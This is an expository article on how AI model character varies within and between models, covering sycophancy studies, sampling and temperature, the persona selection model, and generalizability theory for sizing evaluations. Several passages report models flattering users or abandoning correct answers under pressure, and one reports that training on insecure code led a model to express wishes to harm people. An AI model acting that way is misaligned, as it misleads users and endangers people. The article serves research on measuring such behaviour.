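# Within-model and between-model variation in AI character

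## What AI character is and the levels at which it can vary

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that use billions of learned numbers, called weights, to generate text one small piece at a time. People who use several of these assistants often describe them as having different characters, because one seems warmer and another blunter or quicker to refuse. Character here means the tendencies in judgement, values and manner that a model shows across many situations. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes it from a model's catchphrases and public stereotype. A model's character would remain if the familiar phrases were removed, and people could use it to predict how the model would handle tasks that nobody has tried yet. Loi offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

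Testers infer a model's tendencies from its individual responses, which vary even when the weights stay the same. Within-model variation consists of the differences across repeated responses, prompts and settings. Between-model variation is the difference that remains between models after averaging over all three. Whether a model has a stable character depends largely on the relative size of these two kinds of variation.

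### Where the answer can change

Suppose a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and gets annoyed when the assistant disagrees. Any of the following could affect whether the assistant keeps answering 45.

| Level | What differs | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The random draw behind one response | Nests within a single model, prompt and setting |
| Prompt | The task, and the user's wording of it | Crosses with models |
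| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the conversation | Crosses with models |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls | Crosses with models |
| Instance | One running copy, with its own conversation or task history | Nests within a version, though testers can give the same history to several models |
| Training run | One execution of a training recipe; another random seed gives different weights | Nests within a recipe |
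| Version | One released set of weights | Nests within a family |
| Family | The line of versions from one developer | Contains the versions |

One level is nested within another when each member of the lower level belongs to only one member of the higher level, as GPT-4.1 belongs only to OpenAI's family. Two levels are crossed when every combination of their members is possible, as when a tester can send any prompt wording to any model version. Crossing matters because two models may react differently to the same change of prompt, which statisticians call an interaction.

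Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put the arithmetic dispute and eight other scenes to about 60 models from 13 developers, with a user who pushes for four turns. Parikh ran each scene twice per model, and a panel of language models labelled every transcript as "held" or "folded". The two runs got the same label 90% of the time on the first three scenes and 92% on the other six, so random sampling alone changed the label in only about one pair in ten. Some of this agreement is expected because models folded in only 22% of the transcripts from the first three scenes, and two of those transcripts picked at random would already agree about 66% of the time.

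Wording can matter more. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user over the truth, in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Each factual question was paired with a wrong answer, phrased in 21 ways. Accuracy fell most, to 0.28, when the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and then asked what "we" think. That was 0.29 below the score with no opinion attached. Part of the drop may not be sycophancy, since a model could read the question as a request to report the group's view. The next most damaging phrasing credited the answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 0.16. Whether the user claimed expertise or applied social pressure made almost no difference.

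In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the style of pressure hardly mattered in eight recent models from eight developers, but the task did. After three rounds of pressure, the models had adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles. On personal choices, where no answer is wrong, they endorsed the user's preference 77.0% of the time. A model's single "sycophancy rate" therefore depends partly on the questions in the test.

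There is less evidence about system prompts. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), adding an instruction against sycophancy raised the share of correct responses from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, by up to 7.2 percentage points. An operator could put the same kind of instruction in a system prompt.

The most concrete example involving scaffolds comes from coding agents, which are models that edit and run software. In a test from Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's command-line tool, and in all six in another tool, OpenCode. Six replies per tool are too few to rule out chance. However, *Safety Under Scaffolding*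 (2026) also reports that scaffolding raised resistance to sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others. If so, no single correction for scaffolding would work for all models.

An instance's behavior can also depend on its history with a user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and gave five models either these conversations or a memory profile of the user. With the memory profile, over-agreeable responses rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. They measured agreement in personal advice, so their figures may not apply to correcting facts.

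In Parikh's pressure scenes, newer models gave in less often than older ones, including within most developers' own lines. Between families, the developer did not significantly predict whether a model held its position in the first set of scenes but did in the second, though much of that difference came from one scene, in which a student gives up a nursing degree to run an online shop. The developer better predicted how a model held its position. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings in 77% of first-set transcripts, against an average of 41%, and Google's cited their own rules or their nature as an AI about three times as often as the average. Manner and judgement are both parts of character, but one may be more stable than the other, and they may vary at different levels.

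In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to endorse harmless choices, such as a name for a cat, and compared a neutral question with one ending in "right?". On average, the tag lowered agreement by 7.1, 1.4 and 17.0 points under the three wordings tested. For some models, it raised agreement under one wording and lowered it under another. The models' order was fairly stable, and more consistent across wordings than the direction of the effect on a given model. The effects under the first wording correlated at 0.79 with those under the second and 0.56 with those under the third.

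### Why two samples differ

A language model does not choose a whole reply at once. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, it computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, given all the text so far. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

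where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent choosing between four next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order, the top-scored option, with a probability of 64% and escalates the case with a probability of 20%. Halving the temperature raises the top option's probability to 87%, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 45%. The model's scores are the same in all three cases. Because each token becomes part of the text that determines the next one, an early difference can change the rest of the reply. A reply that opens with "You're right" will probably continue differently from one that opens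 with "Actually".

Samples often differ only in phrasing, as when two differently worded replies both give 45 as the answer. For questions of character, the relevant quantity is the probability that the model corrects the user in a given context. Each response samples that behavior once, and temperature can change the probability.

On shared servers, a model's output often varies between identical requests even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. For example, in standard arithmetic on most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting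 difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identifies changing server load as the main reason hosted models' output varies. A tester who controls the machine can remove most of this variation. Seo and colleagues fixed every such setting, and five repeated runs on 268 questions gave identical output.

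### How a model acquires a default persona

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text that includes novels, forum arguments, news and code. Predicting well requires some grasp of who is speaking, so the model becomes able to continue text in many voices. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the responses they want. This produces a default assistant persona, which is the character the model presents when nobody has asked it for another.

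Some of this work specifically targets character. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* cites a description by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, in which researchers write down traits and the model generates questions relevant to each one. The model then produces several responses and ranks them by how well they express the trait, and these rankings guide training. Lambert compares this with two methods that take fewer resources. Assigning a persona in a prompt "gets shockingly far", but the persona is unstable. Steering, which alters the network's internal activity while it runs, works inconsistently across models. In an experiment Lambert co-authored, trained personas held up best when models were told to break character.

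Developers can also change a model's default character by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that drew on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update changed the model's weights but not the product's name, so "version" here means a set of weights.

### The persona selection model

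The best-known recent account of what such a persona is comes from *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story, and that character's traits largely explain what the system does. They credit earlier writers with the idea.

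Marks and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns how training generalises. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if training has raised the probability that the Assistant is a malicious character, but would be odd if the model had learned only a coding habit. The effect does not appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, presumably because complying with a request implies no malice. Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that write of "our ancestors" as if they were human, and to measurements suggesting that models represent the Assistant with mostly the same internal features as other characters.

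Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered no, and then reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent character and failed. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the same explanation could cover almost any mistake that a person would be unlikely to make.

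They are unsure how complete their account is. On one extreme view, the underlying model has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. On the opposite view, the model is a neutral simulator, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters. An intermediate view is that a simple mechanism switches between personas to pursue an aim that none of them holds. In one experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message promising an appealing task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the same model before post-training chose each result about equally often. The Assistant's preferences seem to affect text outside the Assistant's own turns, but each of the three views can explain why. Anthropic's shorter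 summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less persona-like.

Marks and colleagues do not estimate how much one model should vary, but their account implies that ordinary changes of topic or phrasing should leave the Assistant's traits mostly intact. Larger shifts should occur when the context suggests a different character, and several traits should then change together. Outside the dialogue format, the persona may disappear. For example, when given only a fragment that looked like a programmer's placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a page of computer code.

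Parikh's cat-name experiment is hard to reconcile with the first of these implications. Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?", as a person might if they suspected the user was fishing for approval. Yet when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of 106 models, by 24 points on average. A wary character should notice the user's preference in both cases. Parikh concludes that the models were responding to how the sentence was constructed, which suggests that some within-model variation is better understood as a reaction to surface form than as an expression of persona.

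### The precedent in human psychology

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of studies and found that a person's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted their behaviour in another, with correlations that seldom exceeded about 0.3. Many readers took this as an attack on the idea of personality traits. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are poor measurements, and found that people's behaviour was stable when averaged over many days. This fits the arithmetic, because if single occasions correlate at 0.3, averages over 14 comparable occasions should correlate at about 0.86.

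Mischel and Philip Peake later objected that stability over time is different from consistency across situations. The same distinction applies to AI. A thousand samples from one prompt can show precisely how a model responds to that prompt but very little about how it responds to others.

William Fleeson's work, from 2001 onwards, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. Fleeson had people record their behaviour several times a day and found that a typical person acted in both extraverted and introverted ways within a week or two, but the centre of each person's distribution changed little from week to week. He therefore treated a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behaviour, including its spread. More recently, *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people across two online games, one rewarding specialists and the other flexibility, and found that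 players tended to keep their habits despite the opposite incentives.

Fleeson's definition transfers easily to language models, which produce distributions of behaviour by design, but other parts of the comparison with people do not. Psychologists can take for granted what counts as one person, whereas Douglas and colleagues argue in *The Artificial Self* that one can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity around the instance, the model or the persona. Copies of a model also share their weights, so a thousand instances are more like repeated observations of one subject than a thousand people, and a flaw in the weights is present in all of them.

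Shared weights also make experiments easier to control. A tester can restore a model's exact context and change one word, whereas nobody can return a person to the same moment, with the same memories, and ask a question again. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies with the same weights, context, numerical conditions and stream of pseudo-random numbers must produce the same sequence of tokens. Outside researchers seldom have this much control over commercial models. Some providers let users fix the random seed, but they promise only a best effort at repeatability because their systems can change.

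## How variance is divided and reliability calculated

Outside testers can rarely hold constant the conditions under which a commercial model runs, so they deliberately vary them. They collect many responses and calculate how much of the spread in scores comes from the models, how much from the prompts and how much from chance. Educational researchers developed these methods decades ago for exams, where a mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker; in a study of AI character, the model takes the place of the pupil.

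In an invented example, a tester wants to know how firmly different models hold to a correct answer when a user disputes it. The tester writes several prompts, each containing a dispute like the one over 5 × 9, and sends every prompt to every model several times. Each response gets a score from 0 (the model gives in at once) to 100 (it corrects the user clearly).

### The parts of a score

The standard analysis treats each score as a sum:

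*X*ₘₚₛ = μ + *a*ₘ + *b*ₚ + *c*ₘₚ + *e*ₘₚₛ

*X*ₘₚₛ is the score for sample *s* from model *m* on prompt *p*, and μ is the grand mean, the average over all models, prompts and samples. The model effect *a*ₘ is the model's average score minus the grand mean, and it comes closest to what people mean by character. The prompt effect *b*ₚ is the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers all models' scores equally. The interaction *c*ₘₚ is the difference between a model's average score on a prompt and the score that the model and prompt effects predict. The residual *e*ₘₚₛ is the difference between one sample's score and the average over all samples the model could give to that prompt.

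Suppose the grand mean is 60 and one model averages 7 points above it. A prompt with an angry user lowers all scores by 5 points, and this model's by a further 4. If one sample is 10 points firmer than this model's usual response to that prompt, its score is 60 + 7 − 5 − 4 + 10 = 68.

The analysis assumes that each kind of effect averages zero and is independent of the others, so their variances add up. The variances in the example are as follows.

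| Component | Variance | Share of total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 20% | Some models are firmer than others overall |
| Prompt | 30 | 15% | Some disputes make all models give way more |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 20 | 10% | Models react differently to the same dispute |
| Residual | 110 | 55% | Samples differ for the same model and prompt |
| Total | 200 | 100% | |

A typical model's average therefore lies about 6 points (the square root of 40) from the grand mean, while a typical response lies about 10 points from its own model's average on the same prompt. The last three components are all within-model variation, but they have different implications for character. A hard prompt that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change which model is firmest, but an interaction between model and prompt can.

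Two sets of results can also have the same average but quite different variance components. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from ordinary ability tests. A group of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. Similarly, two models might each resist pressure in 80% of responses, one because it always gives way on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, and the other because it gives way a fifth of the time on every prompt. A user could learn which prompts to avoid with the first model, but avoiding particular prompts wouldn't help with the second.

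### Why prompts and models count as random draws

Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model, where "random" means that the tester treats the prompts and models as samples from larger populations.

For prompts, this follows from the definition of character as a tendency across many situations. Ten particular disputes matter only as examples of disputes in general. NIST makes the same distinction for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the set and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

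The tester has to decide which prompts belong to that population. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, treats a rewording that changes what the test measures as a different test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much this choice can affect the results. Four wordings of a multiple-choice test gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut many responses short. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, making the models look extremely sensitive to phrasing. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format.

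Whether to treat model effects as random or fixed depends on the question. They are random if the claim is about how much AI models differ in general, which requires a population of models, and fixed if it concerns only particular models, such as a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT. Messing treats models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them on purpose. Kishore accepts either treatment, provided that the scope of the conclusion matches it. Models are also not independent of one another, since a few dozen developers produce most of them and each version tends to resemble its predecessor. Testers can allow for this by splitting the model effect into a family effect and a version effect within each family.

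### Estimating the components

The tester sees only scores and has to infer the variances from them. Suppose there are 20 models, 10 prompts and 5 samples for each combination, for 1,000 responses in all. The tester can estimate the residual variance, 110, directly from the spread among samples with the same model and prompt.

The tester then averages the five samples in each combination and removes the differences between models and between prompts. The remaining variance should be about 42. Of this, 110/5 = 22 is sampling noise left after averaging, and the other 20 is the interaction. The models' averages should have a variance of about 44.2. Subtracting 20/10 for the interaction and 110/50 for sampling noise leaves 40 for differences between models. The same calculation with the prompts' averages gives 32.1 − 20/20 − 110/100 = 30 for differences between prompts.

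A variance cannot be negative, but chance sometimes makes one of these subtractions come out below zero. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring. Most current studies use software that estimates all the components at once by restricted maximum likelihood. In Kishore's simulated data, the two methods agreed to three decimal places, and the software handled missing scores better. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

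Both methods need repeated samples to separate the interaction from the residual. With one sample per combination, the tester in the example would find a single component of 130 and could not know that 20 of it came from models reacting differently to prompts. Adding more combinations with one sample each would not solve this. The essay-scoring study had 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of student, task and scoring system, so its highest-order interaction remained mixed with error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) reports the same limit for a design with four crossed factors.

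### Correlations as measures of reliability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. With models as the groups, it is 40/200 = 0.20 in the example. This is also the expected correlation between two responses from the same model to different prompts. A study with only one prompt would get an ICC of 60/170 = 0.35, because its total would exclude prompt variance and its model variance would include the model-by-prompt interaction. Two published ICCs are therefore comparable only if the same conditions varied in both studies.

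Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same test. If each round consists of one sample from one prompt, the expected correlation across models is again 60/170, or 0.35. Averaging 100 samples in each round raises it to 60/61.1, or 0.98. But because both rounds use the same prompt, each model's peculiar reaction to that prompt counts as part of the signal, so a ranking with a reliability of 0.98 could still change a good deal on another prompt. The 90% agreement between Parikh's repeated runs has the same limitation.

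Split-half reliability tests consistency across prompts. The tester divides the prompts into two halves, averages each model's scores within each half and correlates the two sets of averages. With ten prompts and ten samples of each, the halves should correlate at 40/46.2 = 0.87. This understates the reliability of the whole test, because each half has only five prompts. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the length. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

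*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.87 raises its reliability to 0.93. Epstein's case for averaging human behaviour over many days rests on the same formula. The formula applies only if the added material resembles the old material in the relevant respect. To predict the benefit of more prompts, the tester has to start from a correlation between different prompts. The test-retest correlation of 0.35 predicts only the benefit of more samples from the same prompt.

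These measures come from classical test theory, which divides a score into a true value and an error. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) lists it as one of the three prominent theories of measurement. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) points out that the theory has a single error term, which does not separate the sources of error. A tester who finds low reliability therefore cannot tell from the coefficient whether to add prompts or samples.

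### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out at length in 1972, separates the error by source. A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, then uses them to calculate how reliable other designs would be, including designs that nobody has run.

For *P* prompts with *S* samples of each, the generalizability coefficient is

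*G* = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/*P* + σ²ₑ/*PS*),

where σ²ₘ, σ²ₘₚ and σ²ₑ are the variances for models, the interaction and the residual. Prompt variance does not appear, because a hard prompt lowers all models equally and leaves their order alone. This makes *G* a relative coefficient, suitable for rankings. It holds only if all models receive the same prompts. If each model had its own, a model could come first simply by drawing easy ones.

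Some claims concern the level of a score, such as whether a model averages at least 80 or whether it is firmer than a model in another study with other prompts. For these the absolute coefficient, Φ, adds the prompt variance to the error:

Φ = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₚ/*P* + σ²ₘₚ/*P* + σ²ₑ/*PS*).

The example gives these results.

| Design for each model | Responses per model | *G* (relative) | Φ (absolute) |
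|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 sample | 1 | 40/170 = 0.24 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| 1 prompt, 100 samples | 100 | 40/61.1 = 0.65 | 40/91.1 = 0.44 |
| 10 prompts, 10 samples each | 100 | 40/43.1 = 0.93 | 40/46.1 = 0.87 |
| 100 prompts, 1 sample each | 100 | 40/41.3 = 0.97 | 40/41.6 = 0.96 |

The last three designs use the same number of responses. With a single prompt, 100 samples reduce the residual variance from 110 to 1.1 but leave the interaction at 20, because every sample includes the model's particular reaction to that prompt. Even an unlimited number of samples could not raise *G* above 40/60 = 0.67, or Φ above 40/90 = 0.44. Ten prompts reduce the interaction to 2. A hundred prompts reduce it further, but with only one sample of each, the tester could no longer estimate the interaction separately from the residual.

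The same mistake makes error margins too narrow. A tester with 100 samples from one prompt might calculate a model's 95% margin from those samples alone and get about ±2 points. The margin for the model's average over all such prompts should be about ±14, because the choice of prompt adds a variance of 50, which can't be estimated from samples of one prompt. Messing found the same problem in comparisons of chatbot answers scored by a single judge model and prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, a nominal 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. This was worse than with 100 comparisons, because the additional data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

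### Using a pilot to size a study

Kishore's tutorial shows how to plan with these formulas, using simulated data in which the language models act as markers instead of being measured. Three models each score 120 written requests by learners of English, marking every request five times under each of four wordings of the marking instructions, which gives 7,200 scores.

Repeated runs of the same model and wording agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93, and many studies would report only that figure. When differences between markers and between wordings also counted as error, *G* for a single score was only 0.74 and Φ was 0.67. Using five runs instead of one raised *G* to 0.78. Four scores from two wordings and two models gave a *G* of 0.88, and twelve scores from four wordings and three models gave 0.93. Repeating all twelve five times each added only 0.01.

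The same steps work when the tester is measuring models. Suppose the four components in the example came from a pilot, and the tester wants a *G* of at least 0.90 in the main study. The error variance can then be at most 40 × (1/0.90 − 1), or about 4.4. Thirty prompts with one sample each would achieve this, as would ten prompts with five samples each. Five prompts would need 50 samples each, and four prompts would not be enough with any number of samples, because the interaction alone would contribute 20/4 = 5 to the error variance.

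Collecting thirty responses takes less work than collecting fifty, but good prompts take time to write and check. If each new prompt takes as much work, per model, as *k* responses, the best number of samples per prompt is roughly √(*k* × 110/20), or about five when *k* = 4. When new prompts take almost no work, it is best to sample each one once, apart from the few repeats needed to estimate the residual.

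Messing tested this kind of planning on multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the true error was measurable. One plan used each model call on a new question until the questions ran out, then used the remaining calls on new wordings. At larger budgets, this cut the error roughly in half compared with using one wording throughout. Asking each question three times was worse at every budget. In another test, a pilot one-eighth the size of the full study led to the same general advice.

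A pilot is a better guide to the number of runs needed than a standard figure. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of how many brands chatbots recommend, originally proposed fixed numbers of runs for different levels of reliability, but a correction withdrew them because they rested on synthetic data. Under the replacement rule, the number of runs needed for a reliability of 0.80 is four times the ratio of residual variance to the variance between cells, where a cell is one combination of model and prompt. In the example, the residual variance is 110 and the variance between cells is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90, so the rule gives 4 × 110/90, or about five runs. Five runs would tell the cells apart, but with one prompt they would rank the models with a *G* of only 0.49. A tester therefore has to decide what the study should distinguish before applying any such rule.

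### How variance shares mislead

A variance share depends on which models and prompts are selected. If the tester replaced the models with several versions from one family, the between-model variance might fall from 40 to 10. With ten prompts and ten samples each, *G* would then drop from 0.93 to 0.76, although the test would be just as precise. *Classical Test Theory*, a set of course notes, therefore advises researchers to estimate reliability separately for each group they study. The choice of prompts has a similar effect. In Żatuchin's data, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 distinct questions. For Gemini's answers to five versions of one question about gifts, reliability was 0.27 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52), because the differences between versions were too small to detect reliably from the runs. Reporting the variances alongside the shares lets readers see which part of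 the ratio has changed.

The between-model component is also very uncertain when there are only a handful of models. If five models' true averages were known exactly and had a variance of 40, the 95% interval for the variance in the population of models would still run from about 14 to 330. With thirty models, it would run from 25 to 72. These figures assume normally distributed effects and independent models, and versions from one family provide less information than the same number of independent models. In the tutorial, three models gave a model component of 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Adding prompts or samples cannot make up for having too few models. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings where possible and, when there are few models, reporting intervals or limiting the conclusions to the models tested.

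Yes-or-no outcomes pose a problem because their variance depends on their average. If a model holds its position with probability *q*, the variance among its samples is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.02 at 98%. Differences between models also shrink near 0% and 100%. Two models that hold firm in 50% and 70% of responses might score 97.1% and 98.7% on easier prompts that improve both models' odds by the same factor. The gap falls from 20 points to less than 2, although the ratio of their odds is the same. A test that nearly every model passes can therefore make models look alike even when one fails more than twice as often as another. Rating scales with many scores at the top or bottom have the same problem. Very rare failures need different methods, which matter most for alignment guarantees.

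One remedy is to analyse the logarithm of the odds, which has no floor or ceiling, but the shares then refer to a different scale. When Messing did this for the multiple-choice test, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, while the questions' own share hardly changed. Both figures are correct, but readers should not compare shares on different scales.

Many character tests also rely on a judge model, a language model that scores the responses. Messing had three judge models score responses from four models to 36 prompts in a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the overall average, and judges' disagreements about particular responses added another 16.7%. Sampling noise contributed under 0.5% because it largely cancels out in an average. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would have reduced the standard error by 49%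 at nine times the cost.

If one judge scores every model, its general strictness doesn't change their order, but a bias towards certain models can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, notes evidence that judge models give higher marks to models from their own family and to longer responses. With a single judge, this bias would count as a difference in character between the models. Messing's method does not yet measure this interaction between judge and tested model.

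Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Hardy and Kim asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and the models agreed with one another more than with trained human raters. In the tutorial, Kishore gave all the simulated markers the same preference for longer answers. This preference increased the apparent signal, and the combined scores passed every conventional check of agreement with human markers. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between machine and human scores with the length of the answers. High reliability therefore shows that a measurement is repeatable, but separate evidence is needed that it measures the intended trait. Response bias in personality questionnaires raises the same problem.

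If the tester leaves out a factor, its effects can be counted as differences between models. With one prompt, the model component in the example becomes 60, because it includes the interaction. If the tester runs every model in the same scaffold, the scaffold's different effects on the models also count as model differences. Running each model in its own developer's scaffold is worse, because the scaffold's full effect then can't be separated from the model's. If the tester runs some models in March and others in June, the measured differences also include any changes that providers made in between.

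Messing gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks models by their success at command-line tasks. The published error margins, which reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for differences in how six scaffolds affected each model, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

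### What hierarchical Bayesian models add

The UK AI Security Institute has built software that deals with some of these problems. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework for evaluations whose data have several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions, questions within subjects, and model versions within families. The software fits a single statistical model to all the levels and uses a distribution suited to the outcome, so yes-or-no results don't have to be treated as points on a continuous scale.

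The main advantage of hierarchical models with small samples is partial pooling, in which each estimate also uses data from related ones. Suppose a model in the example scores 10 points above the others' average after one response to one prompt. Since *G* for that design is 0.24, the best estimate of the model's true advantage is about 2.4 points. If the lead were still 10 points after ten prompts with ten samples each, *G* would be 0.93 and the estimate would be 9.3. Hierarchical models make this adjustment, known as shrinkage, automatically, and they make it stronger where data are scarce. Without it, the most extreme model in a small study will usually look more unusual than it is.

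Luettgau and colleagues show that pooling also keeps the subject with the most questions from dominating the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, but the hierarchical estimate fell midway between the two subjects' scores. A character test with 900 prompts about politeness and 100 about honesty would need the same correction.

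In a second demonstration, four models attempted up to 165 practical tasks ten times each. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial analysis fitted these results poorly because it gives all tasks of a similar kind about the same chance of success. A beta-binomial analysis, which lets each task have its own success rate, fitted much better. Tests of character may well produce the same pattern if a model reliably gives in to one kind of user and never to another. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* also favours the hierarchical approach for small datasets. Hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a common resampling method.

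Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible values for each variance component, which is useful when there are few models. They also require the tester to specify a prior, a statement of which values were plausible before the data came in. Luettgau and colleagues give an example with a prior under which the standard deviation between models is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points around a 50% success rate. They call such priors mildly informative, and with thousands of questions the data can outweigh them. In a study of character with four or five models, however, the same prior could make the models look similar almost regardless of the results. Testers can check for this by repeating the analysis with a wider prior.

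Their rule for deciding that two models are equivalent is also risky in small studies. They accept equivalence when the narrower of two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model with very little data has a wide interval, which could easily contain the intervals of several models that differ from one another. It would be safer to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 3 points, and calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

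## What personality questionnaires show

Most attempts to measure the character of language models use questionnaires written for people. A personality inventory is a list of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", that a person rates, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The most common inventories cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards worry and low mood. The score for a trait is the average answer to its statements. Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, raises the score. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed statement, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less of the trait, so the scorer flips the answer before averaging, turning a 5 into a 1 and a 4 into a 2.

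### The early case for reliable profiles

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) developed a systematic way to give such tests to a model. Each prompt gave the model a short biography to adopt, such as that of an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, then a test statement and the answer scale. The researchers recorded which of the possible answers, such as "1" or "5", the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not have to write anything. Every statement had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers combined 50 biographies with different wordings of the instructions and the scale to give each test to each model 1,250 times.

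Researchers tested 18 models with two Big Five inventories, one of 300 statements and one of 44, and with 11 tests of related qualities. They first checked internal consistency, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one statement about a trait also score high on the others. They then checked whether the two inventories agreed, and whether their scores were related to the 11 tests as they are in people. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did best. The researchers concluded that some models' scores were reliable and valid under specific prompts.

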